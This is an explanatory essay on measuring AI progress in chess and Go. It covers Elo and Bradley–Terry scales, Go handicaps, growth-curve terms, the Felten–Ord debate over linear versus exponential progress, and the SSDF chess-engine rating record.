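# Is AI progress in chess and Go exponential? Reading and extrapolating ratings on a logarithmic scale

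## Ratings, ranks and growth curves

Chess and Go have the longest numerical records of machine skill. Programmers have entered chess programs in rated play since the 1960s. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both games have numerical measures of playing strength, so people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often use these records to study how machine skill grows. Some see linear progress, some exponential, and some faster than exponential. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure and what they plot it against, so this section begins by explaining the scales.

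### Expected score and the Elo formula

Most chess ratings derive from a system that Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970.

An Elo rating is a tool for predicting results, and the result it predicts is the expected score: a player's average points per game, with a win counted as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.75 fits a player who wins three games in four and loses the other. It fits equally well a player who wins half the games and draws the rest. The formula for player A against player B is:

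expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If the two ratings are equal, the power of ten is 1 and A's expected score is 50%. If A is 100 rating points ahead, the power of ten is about 0.56 and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. At 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or 91%. That is ten times B's score, or odds of 10 to 1. The formula can also be inverted to find the lead that gives a particular score. A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(9), or about 382 points. A 99% score requires a lead of about 798 points.

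The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the zero of the scale has no meaning. FIDE (2023) calls its scale "arbitrary" in its rating regulations, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 2800 is therefore meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool. Ratings of computer programs are comparable with FIDE's ratings of people only if enough games link the two pools.

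After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. FIDE uses 10 for players who have ever reached 2400, 20 for most others, and 40 for newcomers and most juniors. With K at 20, a player who beats someone rated 100 points higher gains 20 × (1 − 0.36), or about 13 points. A rating levels off once the player's results match the expected scores. The rating of a player who wins every game keeps rising, because no finite rating lead gives an expected score of 100%. FIDE's conversion table lists a difference of 800 points for a perfect score, but only "notionally", and the regulations class the true difference as indeterminate. To measure how much stronger a program is than the humans it always beats, testers therefore need opponents that sometimes beat or draw with it, which usually means other programs.

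The formula is also only an approximate model. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and FIDE still uses a table based on that assumption. For a 90% score, the table gives 366 points and the formula gives 382. For a 99% score, they give 677 and 798. An older FIDE handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the table, which is fair for evenly matched players but less so for mismatches. Real games do not follow the table exactly either. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, recalls that his earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 showed a departure from it. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower part of its scale with a one-time increase for players rated below 2000. Researchers who rate machines can use the formula instead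 of the table. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did this when they fitted ratings to matches between about 2,000 programs they had trained to play two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

### Strength as lottery tickets

The formula is a rewritten version of a simpler model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a positive number, the player's Bradley–Terry strength, and

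expected score of A = A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare this to a lottery, and thank the philosopher Toby Ord for the analogy. Each player enters a number of tickets equal to their strength, and the owner of the one ticket picked wins the game. A player with 30 tickets has a 75% chance of beating a player with 10. The chance is the same with 300 tickets against 100, since only the ratio matters.

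To get from tickets to Elo, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength. It becomes 1 / (1 + B's strength / A's strength). That is the Elo formula, provided the ratio of the strengths equals 10 raised to the rating difference over 400. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

r = 400 log10(strength) + a constant

where r is the rating. The constant is the arbitrary zero again: adding points to everyone's rating is the same as multiplying everyone's tickets by one factor.

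Adding Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent, meaning the player's expected score divided by the opponent's. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, and a gain of 400 multiplies them by ten. Doubling the odds takes about 120 points and gives a player an expected score of two-thirds against its former self. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent whose rating stays fixed, then improves until its odds are 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Its Elo lead rises in equal steps, from 0 to 400, 800 and 1,200. Its expected score rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%, with little room to improve after the first step. All three measures describe the same games, and people disagree about which one should be called skill.

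In the lottery model, odds also multiply across a chain of opponents. If A's odds against B are 10 to 1, and B's against C are 10 to 1, then A's odds against C are 100 to 1, even if A and C have never met. Long historical comparisons, such as between a modern chess program and one from the 1970s, typically rely on this assumption. It fails if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, because no allocation of tickets can reproduce those results.

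### Go ranks and handicap stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Go players graded one another long before anyone calculated ratings, and they still use two sets of grades, kyu for learners and dan for advanced players. The British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps* puts a novice at about 35 kyu. The kyu number falls as the player improves, down to 1 kyu. The next grade is 1 dan, and the dan number then rises to a maximum of 9. Other organisations use slightly different scales. In *Dan and Kyu ranks*, from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main Go organisation, the amateur ranks run from 25 kyu to 8 dan.

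Handicaps set the spacing of the grades. When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one takes Black and puts several stones on the board in place of the first move, roughly one for each rank of difference. A 4 dan gives a 1 dan three stones and a 4 kyu seven (1 kyu is the rank directly below 1 dan), so each player should have about an even chance of winning. Few games use more than nine stones.

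One handicap stone per rank is only roughly fair because it slightly favours the stronger player. Moving first in Go is worth about 7 points, so in a game between equals White receives about that many points as compensation, called komi. When players are one rank apart, the weaker one takes Black and White receives no komi. That head start is worth only about half a rank, and larger handicaps fall short by the same amount. In the formula of the European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system*, a handicap of H stones closes a gap of H − 0.5 grades. Pandanet, an online Go server, changed its handicap chart because of this shortfall.

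Professional players have separate dan grades, which are much closer together in strength than amateur grades. The British Go Association estimates that a 1 dan professional is about as strong as a 7 dan amateur, and a 9 dan professional about as strong as a 9 dan amateur would be if one existed, so the eight steps between the professional grades cover about two stones.

Go ranks and Elo ratings therefore measure different things. A rank difference is the size of the head start that makes a game even, while an Elo difference reflects how often the stronger player wins without a head start. The rules of Go don't fix how many Elo points a rank is worth, and in practice the number changes with the players' level. The European Go Federation expects a 20 kyu player to win close to 40% of even games against someone one grade stronger, but a top amateur to win only about 20%, because strong players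 are more consistent and convert a small edge more reliably. (These figures seem to predate an April 2021 revision of the system, which gennan reported at the time in the forum thread *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*.) The federation sets its ratings 100 points apart per grade and varies the win-probability formula with the player's level to make that spacing fit. Unlike in Elo, a 100-point gap therefore predicts different results at different levels, so turning ranks into Elo takes a separate conversion.

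### Growth curves

The words that forecasters use for growth have exact meanings. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, every quantity starts at 10.

| Year | Linear | Power law | Exponential | Superexponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 60 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 80 | 240 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 160 | 1,200 | 30 |
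| 6 | 60 | 360 | 320 | 7,200 | 60 |
| 7 | 70 | 490 | 640 | 50,400 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount in every equal period, here 10 a year.

In power-law growth, a value is proportional to the variable on the horizontal axis raised to a fixed exponent. Here the value is 10 times the square of the year number, so doubling the year number, such as from 1 to 2, 2 to 4 or 3 to 6, multiplies the value by four. The growth factor from one year to the next keeps shrinking.

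Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, here by two. Its graph against time is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Exponential growth can stay below a power law for a while, as it does here until year 7, but it always overtakes the power law eventually.

In superexponential growth, the yearly growth factor rises over time. In the table it is 2, then 3, then 4, so the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale.

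Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. Its column is 60 divided by the years remaining until year 7. The values stay below even those in the linear column until year 6, which makes hyperbolic growth hard to recognise in a short record.

Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so an ordinary plot of Elo against time is a logarithmic plot of strength against time. If the numbers in the table are lottery tickets, the exponential column gains 120 Elo points every year and plots as a straight line, while the superexponential column gains 120, then 191, then 241, and curves upwards. Calling the rating itself exponential is riskier. A rating that went from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 would seem to double each time. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave the yearly gains unchanged, but the same history would become 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, which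 doesn't double.

Terms such as "linear" and "exponential" are ambiguous unless we specify which quantity is growing and what it is plotted against. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points a year while the computing power behind it doubles every year. Its rating is linear in time, but its strength is exponential in time because it multiplies by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, every year. Against computing power, the rating is logarithmic, since each further 50 points requires twice the computing power, and the strength follows a power law. Neumann and Gros give the general rule that if a rating rises as c × log10(X) for some resource X, strength is proportional to X raised to the exponent c/400. For this program the exponent is about 0.42. Some writers call this relation "polynomial in compute".

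Even careful writers can mislabel the relationship between ratings and computing power. Fogelson and colleagues explain that a rating linear in the logarithm of computing power implies a power law in strength, but they then describe results of that kind as "exponential fits between ELO scores and training compute". That description is correct only in the sense that the computing power required rises exponentially with the rating.

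A power law in computing power produces exponential growth over time only while computing power grows exponentially. If the builders of the imaginary program stopped doubling their machines and added the same amount of hardware each year, the power law would still hold, but yearly Elo gains would shrink. Human practice can serve as a third horizontal axis, alongside time and computing power. If a learner had to double their total hours of study to gain each 100 points, then every two years a program gaining 50 points a year would reach a level that takes people twice as many hours to reach.

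If a chess or Go program gains about the same number of Elo points each year, is its progress steady, exponential or something else?

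## Choosing the measure of playing strength

In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy about the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines will set off runaway growth in intelligence. His second post included a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. The ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvement in the inputs had led to "merely linear improvement in the natural measure of output".

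I. J. Good had argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Felten used chess as a model to ask what would happen if designing machines had the same diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the intelligence already reached, then by time T it has grown roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know, and he put the burden of proof on those who predicted an explosion.

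This calculation depends on the choice of Elo. At 50 Elo points per doubling of computing power, strength follows a power law with an exponent of 0.42. If intelligence fed back into machine design under this law, it would grow roughly as T^1.7, which is faster than Felten's curve but not an explosion. At 120 points per doubling, the exponent would be 1 and growth would be exponential, and above 120 it would be hyperbolic. So someone who prefers strength to Elo as the measure can still agree with Felten rather than Good if the returns are low enough.

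### Felten's reply to his readers

Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in quality. Others thought the old trend had been made irrelevant by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and wasn't on the graph. Felten (2018) answered both groups in *Singularity Skepticism 3*.

Felten called the first group's quantity "ExpElo", for exponentiated Elo. It is the same as Bradley–Terry strength. He granted that ExpElo and Elo make the same predictions, that neither has a mathematical advantage, and that anyone can turn a linear metric into an exponential one, or the reverse. He asked which metric is the most natural measure of what we mean by intelligence at chess. He chose Elo, because Arpad Elo proposed it and chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and because the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes (master, expert, A, B and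 so on) that are each 200 points wide.

That is decent evidence that equal Elo steps are convenient for classifying people, but it is weak evidence about capability. The width of 200 points began as a convention. According to University at Buffalo course notes, *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Elo picked 200 as his standard deviation and aimed for a median of 1500 among players keen enough to join the federation. Engineers likewise measure sound on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, but the sound power of a machine that gets 10 decibels louder every year still grows exponentially.

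Felten added that neither curve would continue for long, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a player makes a non-optimal move 1% of the time, and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. The player then errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, whom Felten called God, the player breaks even in the error-free games and at worst loses the others. The player therefore scores at least 25%, which means a rating no more than about 200 points below God's. If errors are independent, about 60% of the games are error-free, and the gap is slightly smaller. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that suggested a rating for God of around 3600. He put Stockfish, the best program on his graph, at around 3400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. At the historical rate of about 50 points a year, he expected the curve to flatten within a few years. This part of his argument applies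 to both Elo and strength, since a perfect player ranks highest on either scale.

In the comments, Sami Liedes argued that the debate over Elo and ExpElo missed the point, because we only have an ordering of players from worse to better and any number we attach to it is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess", but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition system gets wrong.

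Error rates have the same ambiguity, though. A fall from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1% can be read as an improvement of 9 percentage points followed by one of 0.9, or as two tenfold improvements. Fogelson and colleagues discuss both readings. Someone satisfied with near-perfect accuracy will care about the percentage points, while the factors matter to anyone who needs ever more "nines" of reliability (90%, 99%, 99.9%).

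### Ord's case for strength

Toby Ord argues that linear progress in Elo "is really exponential progress in the raw quantity". In a comment on Jacob Hilton's post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, he calls Bradley–Terry models "the natural way of representing noisy contests like chess ability" and Elo an inferior way, because in a Bradley–Terry model the odds of winning are the ratio of the two players' strengths. He says the conversion to Elo adds three arbitrary constants (the base of 10, the multiplier of 400 and the 1,200 or so added at the end) to match the ratings that chess players used before Elo.

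The constants are a weak reason to reject the logarithm, because the natural logarithm of strength has none of them and would still plot a program's record as a straight line. The simplicity of the odds is a better reason, and Hilton's post contains another. Suppose each player draws as many random numbers as they have tickets, and the largest number wins. If one player draws 30 numbers and the other 10, the largest of the 40 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins 75% of the time. Strength is then the number of draws, so strengths can be added, and two players who pool 30 draws and 10 draws have a strength of 40. If chess worked like this, it would be reasonable to call a player with twice the tickets twice as good. But this is a toy model, and chess has no obvious way to add two players' strengths.

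*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects many other derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula, including ones from entropy maximisation, theories of psychological choice, the norms of pub pool and the British playground game of conkers. They are good evidence that the formula is natural, but they give no reason to prefer Elo or strength, because the formula gives the same win probabilities on either scale.

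Elo is arguably simple too. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that a given Elo lead means the same expected score at every level. Suppose B scores 64% against A, and C scores 64% against B. It seems natural to say that C is better than B by as much as B is better than A, and in Elo both gaps are 100 points. But if A has 100 tickets, B has 178 and C has 316, so the second gap in tickets is much larger than the first. Ord could answer that "as much better" should mean an equal ratio of tickets, but equal ratios of tickets are equal gaps in Elo.

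### One record in four measures

Game results show how often one player beats another as well as who is better, which is more than Liedes allowed. They can also be evidence against a rating formula. Lewis mentions that chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted, though FIDE has kept the normal curve. Once we accept the logistic formula, enough results will determine the rating difference between any two players. But no number of games can determine whether we should call the rating or its exponential "capability", because both scales predict the same score in every game.

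The table below shows a hypothetical program that gains 50 Elo points a year, the historical rate that Felten quoted. Its opponent stays at 2800 and has 100 tickets. The example assumes no draws, so the expected score equals the win rate.

| Year | Elo rating | Strength (tickets) | Win rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2400 | 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 2600 | 32 | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 2800 | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
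| 12 | 3000 | 316 | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 16 | 3200 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 3400 | 3,162 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 24 | 3600 | 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The rating grows linearly over time, while the strength grows exponentially. The win rate follows an S-shaped curve. The loss rate falls towards zero, and in the later years its decay is close to exponential, with a drop by a factor of about three every four years.

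The program improved in the same way throughout, but an analyst who tracked only the win rate would see rapid gains between years 4 and 12, then a slowdown. Extending those gains in a straight line would give her a forecast of 102% in year 16. An analyst who counted tickets would report that the last four years brought more than twice as much progress as all the years before. Given this record, Felten and Ord would both forecast a win rate of 99.7% in year 28.

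### Rich and poor developers

The choice of measure matters more for the question that Fogelson and colleagues ask, which is whether developers whose spending on computing power grows exponentially will stay ahead of those with small fixed budgets. The effective computing power of developers with fixed budgets also grows exponentially, though more slowly, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the performance gap between two such developers eventually shrinks to zero, whatever their growth rates, and "mighty" if it doesn't. The definitions cover measures that change smoothly with computing power and never fall as it rises.

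According to their simplest theorem, any measure with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. The richer developer only gets close to it earlier.

For measures without an upper bound, the boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Suppose the poor developer's computing power doubles every year and the rich developer's quadruples. They have had 10 and 20 doublings after 10 years, and 1,000 and 2,000 after 1,000 years. If performance is the number of doublings, which is a single logarithm, the gap grows from 10 to 1,000. If performance is the base-2 logarithm of the number of doublings, the scores are 3.3 and 4.3 after 10 years, and 10 and 11 after 1,000 years, so the gap stays at 1. By the theorem, an unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, given a technical condition that excludes erratic growth.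 Each extra point on the log log scale already requires squaring the computing power, so an unbounded meek measure must grow very slowly.

A third theorem extends the classification to developers whose computing power grows as a power law over time instead of exponentially. Such a slowdown would delay convergence, but it wouldn't change a measure's classification from meek to mighty.

Win rate against a fixed opponent is therefore meek. Strength that follows a power law in computing power is mighty, and so is an Elo rating that gains a fixed number of points per doubling of that power. Felten and Ord's disagreement doesn't affect this classification, although the gap grows linearly when measured in Elo and exponentially when measured in tickets.

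Suppose two programs both start at 2400, and the poor developer's gains 50 points a year while the rich developer's gains 100. In years 4, 8, 16 and 24, the Elo gap between them is 200, 400, 800 and 1,200 points, while the gap between their win rates against the 2800-rated opponent is 26, 41, 9 and 1 percentage points. If the programs play each other in year 24, the rich developer's program should win 99.9% of the games, even though the two are almost equally good at beating the 2800-rated opponent.

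Which gap matters depends on what people want. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans has no reason to pay for more. They also imagine two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants a higher share of it to be correct, which can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to complete ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting from larger models.

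They classify strength as mighty on the condition that it is unbounded, which they note may depend on the game and the possibility of draws. Felten's argument about God implies that chess has a maximum strength. If so, strength at chess is meek too, by their theorem, and the practical question is how far away the maximum is.

### Does capability have a vertical axis?

Two forum essays from 2026 raise a broader doubt about how AI progress is measured. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob argues that most AI test scores can rank systems loosely and track milestones, but can't show that progress is slowing or that we are halfway to some goal. For example, a jump of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems.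 Lewis argues that AI capability in general has no good vertical axis at all. On a good axis, equal steps would always represent equal amounts, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Every score we have measures something related to capability, but nobody knows how the two correspond.

Both essays are less critical of measures used for games. Vaintrob lists Elo among the "toy" metrics, whose units are intrinsic to the activity. Lewis thinks, with some reservations, that being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess, because much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake. They also draw with each other so often that tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions to find out which program is stronger.

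Lewis also gives an example in which one applicant is 10% more productive than another. An interviewer who can detect differences of 1% will pick the better applicant much more reliably than one who only notices differences of 50%. Elo ratings calculated from the first interviewer's decisions would therefore put the two applicants much further apart than ratings calculated from the second's.

In chess, the measured gap between two players depends on whether we count games or matches. A player who wins 64% of games, with no draws, will win about 81% of best-of-nine matches. The odds are 1.78 to 1 for a game and 4.3 to 1 for a match, which correspond to Elo gaps of 100 and about 250 points between the same two players. So "twice as good" can only mean something like "twice the odds in a single game", which makes it harder to regard strength as a raw quantity inside the player.

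Another of Lewis's arguments seems weaker. He applies it to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible. But whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest increase exceeds the entire previous total. This is true of bacteria in a flask, and it is no reason to stop measuring their growth by counting them. The argument does show that people don't usually talk about capability this way. Lewis allows that our intuitions may be logarithmic, as our hearing roughly is.

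### What a change of scale leaves intact

Any scale that always gives a better player a better score, even a distorted one, preserves the order of the players and the date when one overtakes another. For example, the invented program catches up with its opponent in year 8 in every column of the table.

Time lags also don't depend on which measure of playing strength we choose, because we measure them along the horizontal axis. The rich developer's program reaches 2800 in year 4 and 3200 in year 8. The poor developer's program reaches those ratings in years 8 and 16, so its lag grows from four years to eight, even though the gap in win rates is closing by then. The amount of computing power that one program needs to match another doesn't depend on the measure either.

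The shape of a progress curve depends on the scale we choose, because stretching some parts of the vertical axis and compressing others can make any steadily rising record look straight, accelerating or slowing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for instance, uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon to put it on "an approximately linear scale". On the raw scale, even ordinary exponential growth would look like acceleration.

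A sudden change of pace is an exception. If a program's yearly Elo gain doubles overnight, the rates at which it gains tickets and win percentage also double at that moment, because the program is at the same point on each scale just before and just after. A smooth change of scale can't remove a corner from a graph, so explaining one away requires a scale that has a corner itself. Lewis proposes this kind of explanation for an apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024. METR's tests join a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and he suspects that the trend steepened because models crossed from one set to the other.

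A commenter on Vaintrob's post asked when we can rely on straight lines to stay straight, even if the scale is warped. A warped scale can work well for forecasting an overtaking date if the past trend is regular on it. But choosing the scale after seeing the data is risky, because almost any record will look straight on some scale. Felten's point that Elo is older than the AI debate is more useful here than in his own argument, because it means nobody designed Elo to make the progress of chess programs look straight.

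The safest rule is to choose the question first, and then the measure.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| When will a program overtake a given player? | The scale on which past progress is most regular, preferably one chosen in advance |
| How often will it beat an opponent who isn't improving? | Win rate |
| How often will it fail when failures are costly? | Loss rate or its logarithm |
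| Who will win when two improving programs meet? | Elo difference or ratio of strengths |
| How far behind is one developer? | Years, or the computing power needed to catch up |
| How much does extra computing power help? | Elo points per doubling |

The table omits the question "Is progress exponential?" because the answer depends on which quantity is measured. If a program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly, as Felten says, and the odds grow exponentially, as Ord says. To decide which of the two should be called capability, we need something from outside the game results, such as how much practice people need to reach each level.

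## Plotting chess ratings against time

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) produced the longest record for checking whether chess programs' Elo ratings have risen in a straight line. Its members played programs against one another and published ratings from 1984 to the end of 2023. Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* covers 164,540 games among 440 entrants, each a program on a particular machine.

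### Building the series

The association used Elo's formulas to calculate each entrant's rating from its opponents' average rating and the points it scored against them, as explained in the association's answers to common questions, including *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*. The games were slow, with two hours per player for the first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*.

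Plotting the highest rating at the end of each year is the simplest way to turn the lists into a record of progress. The table gives a selection of these ratings, plus one from July 2020. The last column starts at 1631 and rises by 54 points a year.

| Year | Highest-rated program | Rating | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 1955 |
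| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 2225 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 2495 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 2819 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 2873 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 2927 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 3197 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | 3413 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish 11 | 3558 | 3548 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 3737 |

*The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) gives the July 2020 rating, which is 1,927 points above the 1984 rating, a gain of about 54 points a year over 35.5 years. A gain of 54 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(54/400), or 1.36. At that rate the odds double every 2.2 years and grow tenfold every 7.4 years. Over the whole period they grew by a factor of about 66,000, so the formula predicts that the Novag machine would score one point in about 66,000 games against Stockfish 11. This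 prediction depends on results against a long chain of intermediate opponents.

The figure of 54 is an average between two endpoints, so it depends on where the series stops. If the series stops at the end of 2023, the average is 50.

Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts the same record from 1985 to 2023. Its figures up to 2019 came through Chess.com, and the compilers extracted some of them by hand from a video. The SSDF's own lists are safer for exact values and include error margins.

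### The jump in 2008

The largest departure from the line came in 2008. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports a four-year discontinuity in the SSDF record that year, but none of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

A discontinuity in this sense is a jump above the existing trend, and its size is the number of extra years the trend would have needed to reach the same level. As a rough example, the top year-end rating rose by about 57 points a year from 1984 to 2007. In 2008 it rose by 303 points, or 5.3 years of progress at the old rate. Only one year had passed, so the rating was about four years ahead of the trend. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a rise of about 620 points that year, to a level the top rating didn't reach until 2020.

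AI Impacts assumed a linear trend in Elo. A straight-line extrapolation of strength itself, rather than its logarithm, would repeatedly underestimate how strong the programs became.

The jump had two causes, according to a 2013 report by Katja Grace that AI Impacts quotes. The SSDF moved some programs from a single-core Athlon processor to a much faster quad-core machine, and Deep Rybka 3 took over from Rybka 2.3.1. The average program on the list gained about 120 points at the time. Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, also recorded huge jumps around then without changing their hardware, but the SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger. Subtracting those 120 points leaves a rise of 183, which is about two years ahead of schedule instead of four.

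The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* disagrees. Asked about the jump in the comments, its author called it an artefact of the SSDF list and said similar lists don't have it. Grace's account is more convincing because she compared the lists and explained the difference in size. Either way, the top rating barely moved for the next five years, and by 2013 its lead over the straight line had shrunk to 44 points.

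### Hardware and time limits

The SSDF tested on standard machines, which it replaced every few years. Between replacements, changes in the top rating came mainly from better software. Each replacement added several years of hardware progress at once. The curve is therefore less smooth than it would be for someone who bought a new computer every year.

The July 2020 list has ratings for ten programs on both the SSDF's quad-core machine of 2008 and the eight-core machine that replaced it in 2017. All ten rated higher on the newer machine, by between 16 and 62 points and by 39 on average. The difference was larger for Marvin 5.1.0, whose ratings on the two machines are almost 100 points apart in *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01*.

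The "new" machine was old by the end of the record, and a commenter on Sandin's final list asked for an upgrade to a 12-core processor about four times as fast. Lc0, which topped that list, ran on a graphics card, so even the leading entrants didn't share the same hardware.

The SSDF series therefore reflects improvements in both software and home computers. Separating the two requires running old and new programs on equal hardware. The series also leaves out special-purpose machines such as Deep Blue. *A closer look at chess scalings* includes Deep Blue in its graph with a rating of 2900. It acknowledges that this figure was set "a bit arbitrarily", based on Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov, who was rated about 2860.

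Time limits also affect the slope. Computer Chess Index (2026) has ratings for successive versions of the open-source program Stockfish at short, long and very long time limits. Between Stockfish 10, from November 2018, and Stockfish 18, from January 2026, the gain was 424 points in short games, 305 in long ones and 272 in very long ones. That is 59 points a year in short games and 38 in very long ones. With more time, the weaker version can avoid more of its mistakes, and more games end in draws. Because the slopes differ, a trend from fast games shouldn't be joined to the SSDF's ratings, which come from slow games.

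### The link to human ratings

The SSDF set the overall level of its ratings using several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments. It used the Swedish rating scale and estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength. At 54 points a year, that difference equals almost three years of progress.

Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions in the rating level between 1985 and 1989, the largest of about 70 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, when the top programs looked too strong compared with people. Together they total about 280 points. A reduction doesn't change predictions within one list, but it creates a false drop in a plot that combines ratings from before and after it. If the 1984 rating of 1631 came before all seven reductions and nobody adjusted it, the true slope would be about 62 points a year instead of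 54.

Subtracting a constant also can't correct a stretched scale, because it leaves the slope unchanged. If a 200-point lead over another program were worth only 150 points against people, the slope would be too steep in human terms. The complaint that the top ratings were too high suggests such a problem but doesn't prove it.

This matters most when computer and human ratings are close. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) treats 2006 as the year machines overtook people, because Rybka's 2902 was higher than Kasparov's 2851. That 51-point gap is smaller than the correction made in 2000, and much smaller than the difference between the Swedish and American scales.

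### Opponents and chance

A program's rating also depends on its opponents. When Komodo 11.01 topped the SSDF list in 2017 with 3406, a forum user called Milos complained in the thread *In case you missed it* that its opponents were two older versions of itself, two outdated versions of Stockfish and several weaker programs. The objection is reasonable, because a new version may be especially good at exploiting an old one's weaknesses. But the choice of opponents made little difference here. By July 2020 Komodo 11.01 had played 1,394 games, including many against newer versions of Stockfish, and its rating was 3397.

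Stockfish 12 is a more worrying example. It was the first version to judge positions with a neural network, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that tests during development put it about 130 points above Stockfish 11. On the final SSDF list the gap is 18 points. The error margins on the two ratings could widen that to about 60, but not to 130. Slower games and a wider range of opponents probably account for much of the remaining difference, though these results can't separate the two effects.

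Chance also tends to inflate the top rating on a list, because the program with the highest of many uncertain estimates has probably been lucky so far. Stockfish 11 was rated 3558 after 330 games, with an error margin of more than 40 points in each direction, and 3529 on the final list. Lc0 0.29.0 lost 24 points between its first and second lists, after more than 300 further games. A series of year-end top ratings is therefore slightly too high, especially in years when the leader was new. Using the latest estimate for every program reduces this bias, provided all the ratings come from the same list.

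### The record to late 2026

The SSDF's final list puts Lc0 at 3586 and Stockfish 16 at 3582. The top ten entrants are within 30 points of one another, which is about the error margin on Lc0's rating.

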